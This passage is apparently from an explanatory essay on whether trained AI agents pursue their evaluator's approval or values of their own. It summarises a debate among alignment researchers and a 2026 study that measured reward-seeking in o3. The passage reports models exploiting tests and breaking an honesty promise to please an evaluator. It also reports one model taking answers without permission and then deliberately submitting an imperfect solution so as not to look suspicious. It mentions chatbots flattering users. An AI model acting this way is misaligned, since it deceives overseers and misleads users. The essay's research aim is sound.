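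The same problem could arise in training an agent to value diamonds. If the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the developers reward it because they mistake the picture for real diamonds, they may teach it to value pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and later find that it fills the universe with quartz. In both cases, the agent sincerely pursues its values, but its developers get something they didn't want.

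Turner replied that many imperfections in values are harmless. For example, a value that took over all his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code, and did nothing the rest of the time, probably wouldn't change how his life went. Shah answered that he had a different kind of error in mind. Losing one small influence may not matter, but an agent that wants pictures of diamonds will pursue them with all its intelligence.

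Each of them seems right about the kind of error he describes, and the second kind is the one to worry about in systems trained on approval. A chatbot might come to value agreeing with users because they rewarded agreement. It could then flatter people into bad decisions without ever thinking about its evaluator or searching for the evaluator's errors. The chatbots that learned manipulation from simulated users' feedback may have worked this way.

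Another participant suggested that developers face two problems with evaluation-seeking agents but only one with agents that have instilled values. For evaluation-seeking agents, they have to make the agents pursue the evaluations and also make the evaluations good. Shah didn't think the number of problems settled the comparison, because one large problem can be worse than two small ones.

### Does the evaluator have to withstand everything?

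An evaluator that is wrong about some plans can still be safe if the agent can't find those plans. Shah therefore rejected the claim that evaluation-seeking agents are doomed unless the evaluator is perfect. Turner had mostly imagined an evaluator that reads a finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain strand of DNA and release it in a pond. A better evaluator could also examine the reasoning behind the plan and the agent's whole training history. It could reject any plan that would make the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

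Dai made a similar point about Turner and Baker's 5,000-year evaluation. If he were the evaluator, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan, and return an error if he still didn't feel safe reading it. Turner replied that any procedure that isn't perfectly robust would still be hacked. That is true if the agent searches every possible plan, but no real agent can do that, so Turner's reply doesn't rule out Shah's weaker standard.

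Turner's argument is most convincing for an evaluator that is simple and stays the same while the agent improves. The mother in his story never learns what her son is doing. An evaluator that became more capable along with the agent, and could ask it questions, would be harder to exploit. The Go experiments give some reason to doubt that it would be secure, since even the hardened programs lost to new attackers. But an evaluator can reject an unfamiliar plan, while the Go programs had to play on from unfamiliar positions.

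Turner also points out that people consider only a few plans at a time. He thinks he usually considers at most three, and that most of the work is in coming up with them. Shah didn't think the small number provided any safety without an account of where the plans come from. In the toy case where one plan in 10,000 is manipulative, three random plans have a 0.03% chance of including a manipulative one. If training has made half of the agent's ideas manipulative, the chance is 87.5%. Turner's explanation relies on the agent's values shaping which ideas it has, so the outcome depends heavily on whether training has given it the right values.

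Developers can also undo the benefit of an agent's good values by selecting among its proposals. If an honest agent writes 10,000 proposals and the developers keep the one that an approval model scores highest, they may choose one that is unintentionally misleading.

### Would an agent with good values have to guard against itself?

Turner's contrast depends on the value-child wanting to avoid errors, but Shah doubted that this distinguished the value-child from the evaluation-child. Shah imagined an agent that values diamonds and finds it can save energy by letting some impurities into them. The agent runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is large. It now has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Its search for efficient plans is in effect also a search for errors in its concept of a diamond, and it has to spend effort making that concept more precise.

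Turner answered that this agent *wants* to get the concept right, whereas an evaluation-seeking agent looks for mistakes because they raise its score. Shah replied that something is a mistake only relative to some standard. If Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, deluding himself is not a mistake by his own standards. It is a mistake only by the standards of someone who wanted him to make diamonds. By that outside standard, an agent with slightly wrong instilled values has the same fault, because it also pursues things that score well on its values and badly on ours.

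This reply weakens Turner's claim that evaluation-seeking agents are uniquely at odds with themselves, but the two kinds of agent still differ in practice. An agent that cares about diamonds and is unsure about impurities has a reason to ask people what they meant, while an agent that wants a high rating has a reason to ask only if asking raises the rating.

People are the best examples we have of agents with values of their own, and Dai pointed out that they fool themselves quite often. Turner attributed most such cases to other people, who design ideas to win converts. Dai thought that many strange religions and ideologies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society, he argued, would have to do as much searching as a society does, so it might encounter just as many dangerous ideas. This persuaded Turner that dangerous ideas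 were more common than he had assumed. His claim that reflective agents would avoid them remains plausible, but he supported it only with stories and a sketch of a program.

In 2022, Turner hoped that developers wouldn't get evaluation-seeking agents even if they tried to design them. Shah similarly thought it likely that most systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals. But they disagreed about which research to pursue. Turner wanted to study how training forms values and thought that work on unexploitable evaluators would waste time. Shah wanted good evaluators for both kinds of system, because developers need them during training to notice when a system is learning the wrong values.

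### Which kind does training produce?

As Turner emphasises, a high score during training strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, so scoring a system doesn't automatically make it aim for the score. If a system solves a problem because it is trying to help, training strengthens its attempts to help, whereas a system that solves the problem by working out what the evaluator will check gets better at doing that. When the evaluator rewards what the developers intended, both systems behave identically and get the same score.

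In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them. They call a system reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its evaluator and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the evaluator rewards. Reward-seeking is broader than Turner's category because it is a matter of degree and includes systems that want approval only as a means to something else, such as a system that might seek high ratings so that nobody retrains it.

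The method changes what a model believes about its evaluator. The researchers take two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. The first copy's documents describe a world in which the automated evaluator prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the copies serve users, each should write the quotation marks its users prefer, and if they serve the evaluator, each should write the kind its evaluator prefers.

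The prompt had to describe the users' preference as well as the evaluator's. Otherwise, a model trying to please users might infer that they like double quotation marks because the evaluator does, and the researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. But when the prompt states the preferences, models may recognise that they are being tested. In one selected example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and evaluator as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

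The score is the gap between the two copies in log-odds. If *R*₁ is the rate of a behaviour in the copy whose evaluator prefers it, and *R*₂ the rate in the copy whose evaluator prefers the opposite, the gap is

log(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means that the model follows the evaluator more than the other party.

The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the evaluator, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had been trained to please. The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

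In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the evaluator rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the evaluator rewarded finishing | Broke it when the evaluator rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
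|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Early in the run, the model's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the evaluator rewarded finishing. Late in the run, that belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70. The model often made its choice explicit in its written reasoning.

Results for harmless coding-style choices were similar but weaker. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the evaluator as training went on, though the trend's strength varied between sets. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the evaluator in particular, rather than to anything the documents described.

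Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b moved towards the evaluator's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit the tests that scored its work moved by 86 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which models trained to exploit their tests behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Telling models during training that the exploit was acceptable reduced this effect but didn't always prevent it.

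### Signs of the same behaviour in other models

Evidence from outside the experiment comes mostly from developers' own reports, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical evaluator would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

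A model may also take its evaluator into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of an evaluator in about 5% of sampled episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the evaluator, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which indicates that it had been using that representation.

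These reports show that ordinary training can produce systems that care about their scores to some degree, contrary to what Turner hoped. They don't show that any system is purely evaluation-seeking. Even the late version of o3 kept its promise 13% of the time when it believed that breaking the promise would be rewarded, and the researchers treat the tendency as varying with the situation. In programming tasks that resemble its training, a model might think about evaluators, while in ordinary conversation it might try to please the user.

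The o3 results also come from a training run without the safety training released models receive. That training might reduce the tendency, or it might teach the model that evaluators reward honesty in certain recognisable situations. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, safety training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its evaluators, which tentatively supports the second possibility.

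The experiment also didn't directly test whether the model would search for errors, because the documents told it what the evaluator preferred. An agent that follows a known preference may be unable or unwilling to look for an unknown one. The cases of cheating are closer to such a search, because the models found weaknesses that nobody had described to them. But most of those weaknesses were in automatic tests of computer code, and none of the reports describes a model planning to manipulate a person to raise an approval model's score.

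### What would tell the two kinds apart?

A useful test has to create a conflict between the evaluation and what it is supposed to measure, without the system recognising it as a test. Changing the system's beliefs through training documents is the best method so far, but some models seldom recalled the planted information during tasks, and the documents can have side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies controls for part of this effect, but the researchers can't rule out other differences between the documents.

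Developers could extend the method to manipulative plans by teaching one copy of a model that its evaluator overrates plans that hide their costs, and another copy that the evaluator catches such plans. Both copies would also learn that users want to know the costs. If the model sought good evaluations, the first copy would hide costs more often than the second, whereas both would reveal them if it cared about users.

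Turner's account also suggests that an evaluation-seeking agent, if offered the plan with the highest possible rating, would want to carry it out without knowing anything else about it. The value-child would regard such a plan as suspicious, or at most as a curiosity. Developers could also let a system come across a flaw in its own evaluator and see whether it reports the flaw or exploits it. Reporting would be weak evidence of good values, because a system that suspected a test might report the flaw to score well.

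Examining a system's internals could help with that problem, as in the experiment on Claude Fable 5. If a system stays just as honest when its representation of the evaluator is suppressed, its honesty probably doesn't depend on being graded. Developers would still have to find the right representation, and a system might have more than one representation of its evaluator.

None of these tests would detect a system that had come to value users' agreement for its own sake. Changing its beliefs about the evaluator would not affect its behaviour, and it would have no interest in a flaw that raised its score. It would still flatter people, so developers would have to look for the flattery directly.
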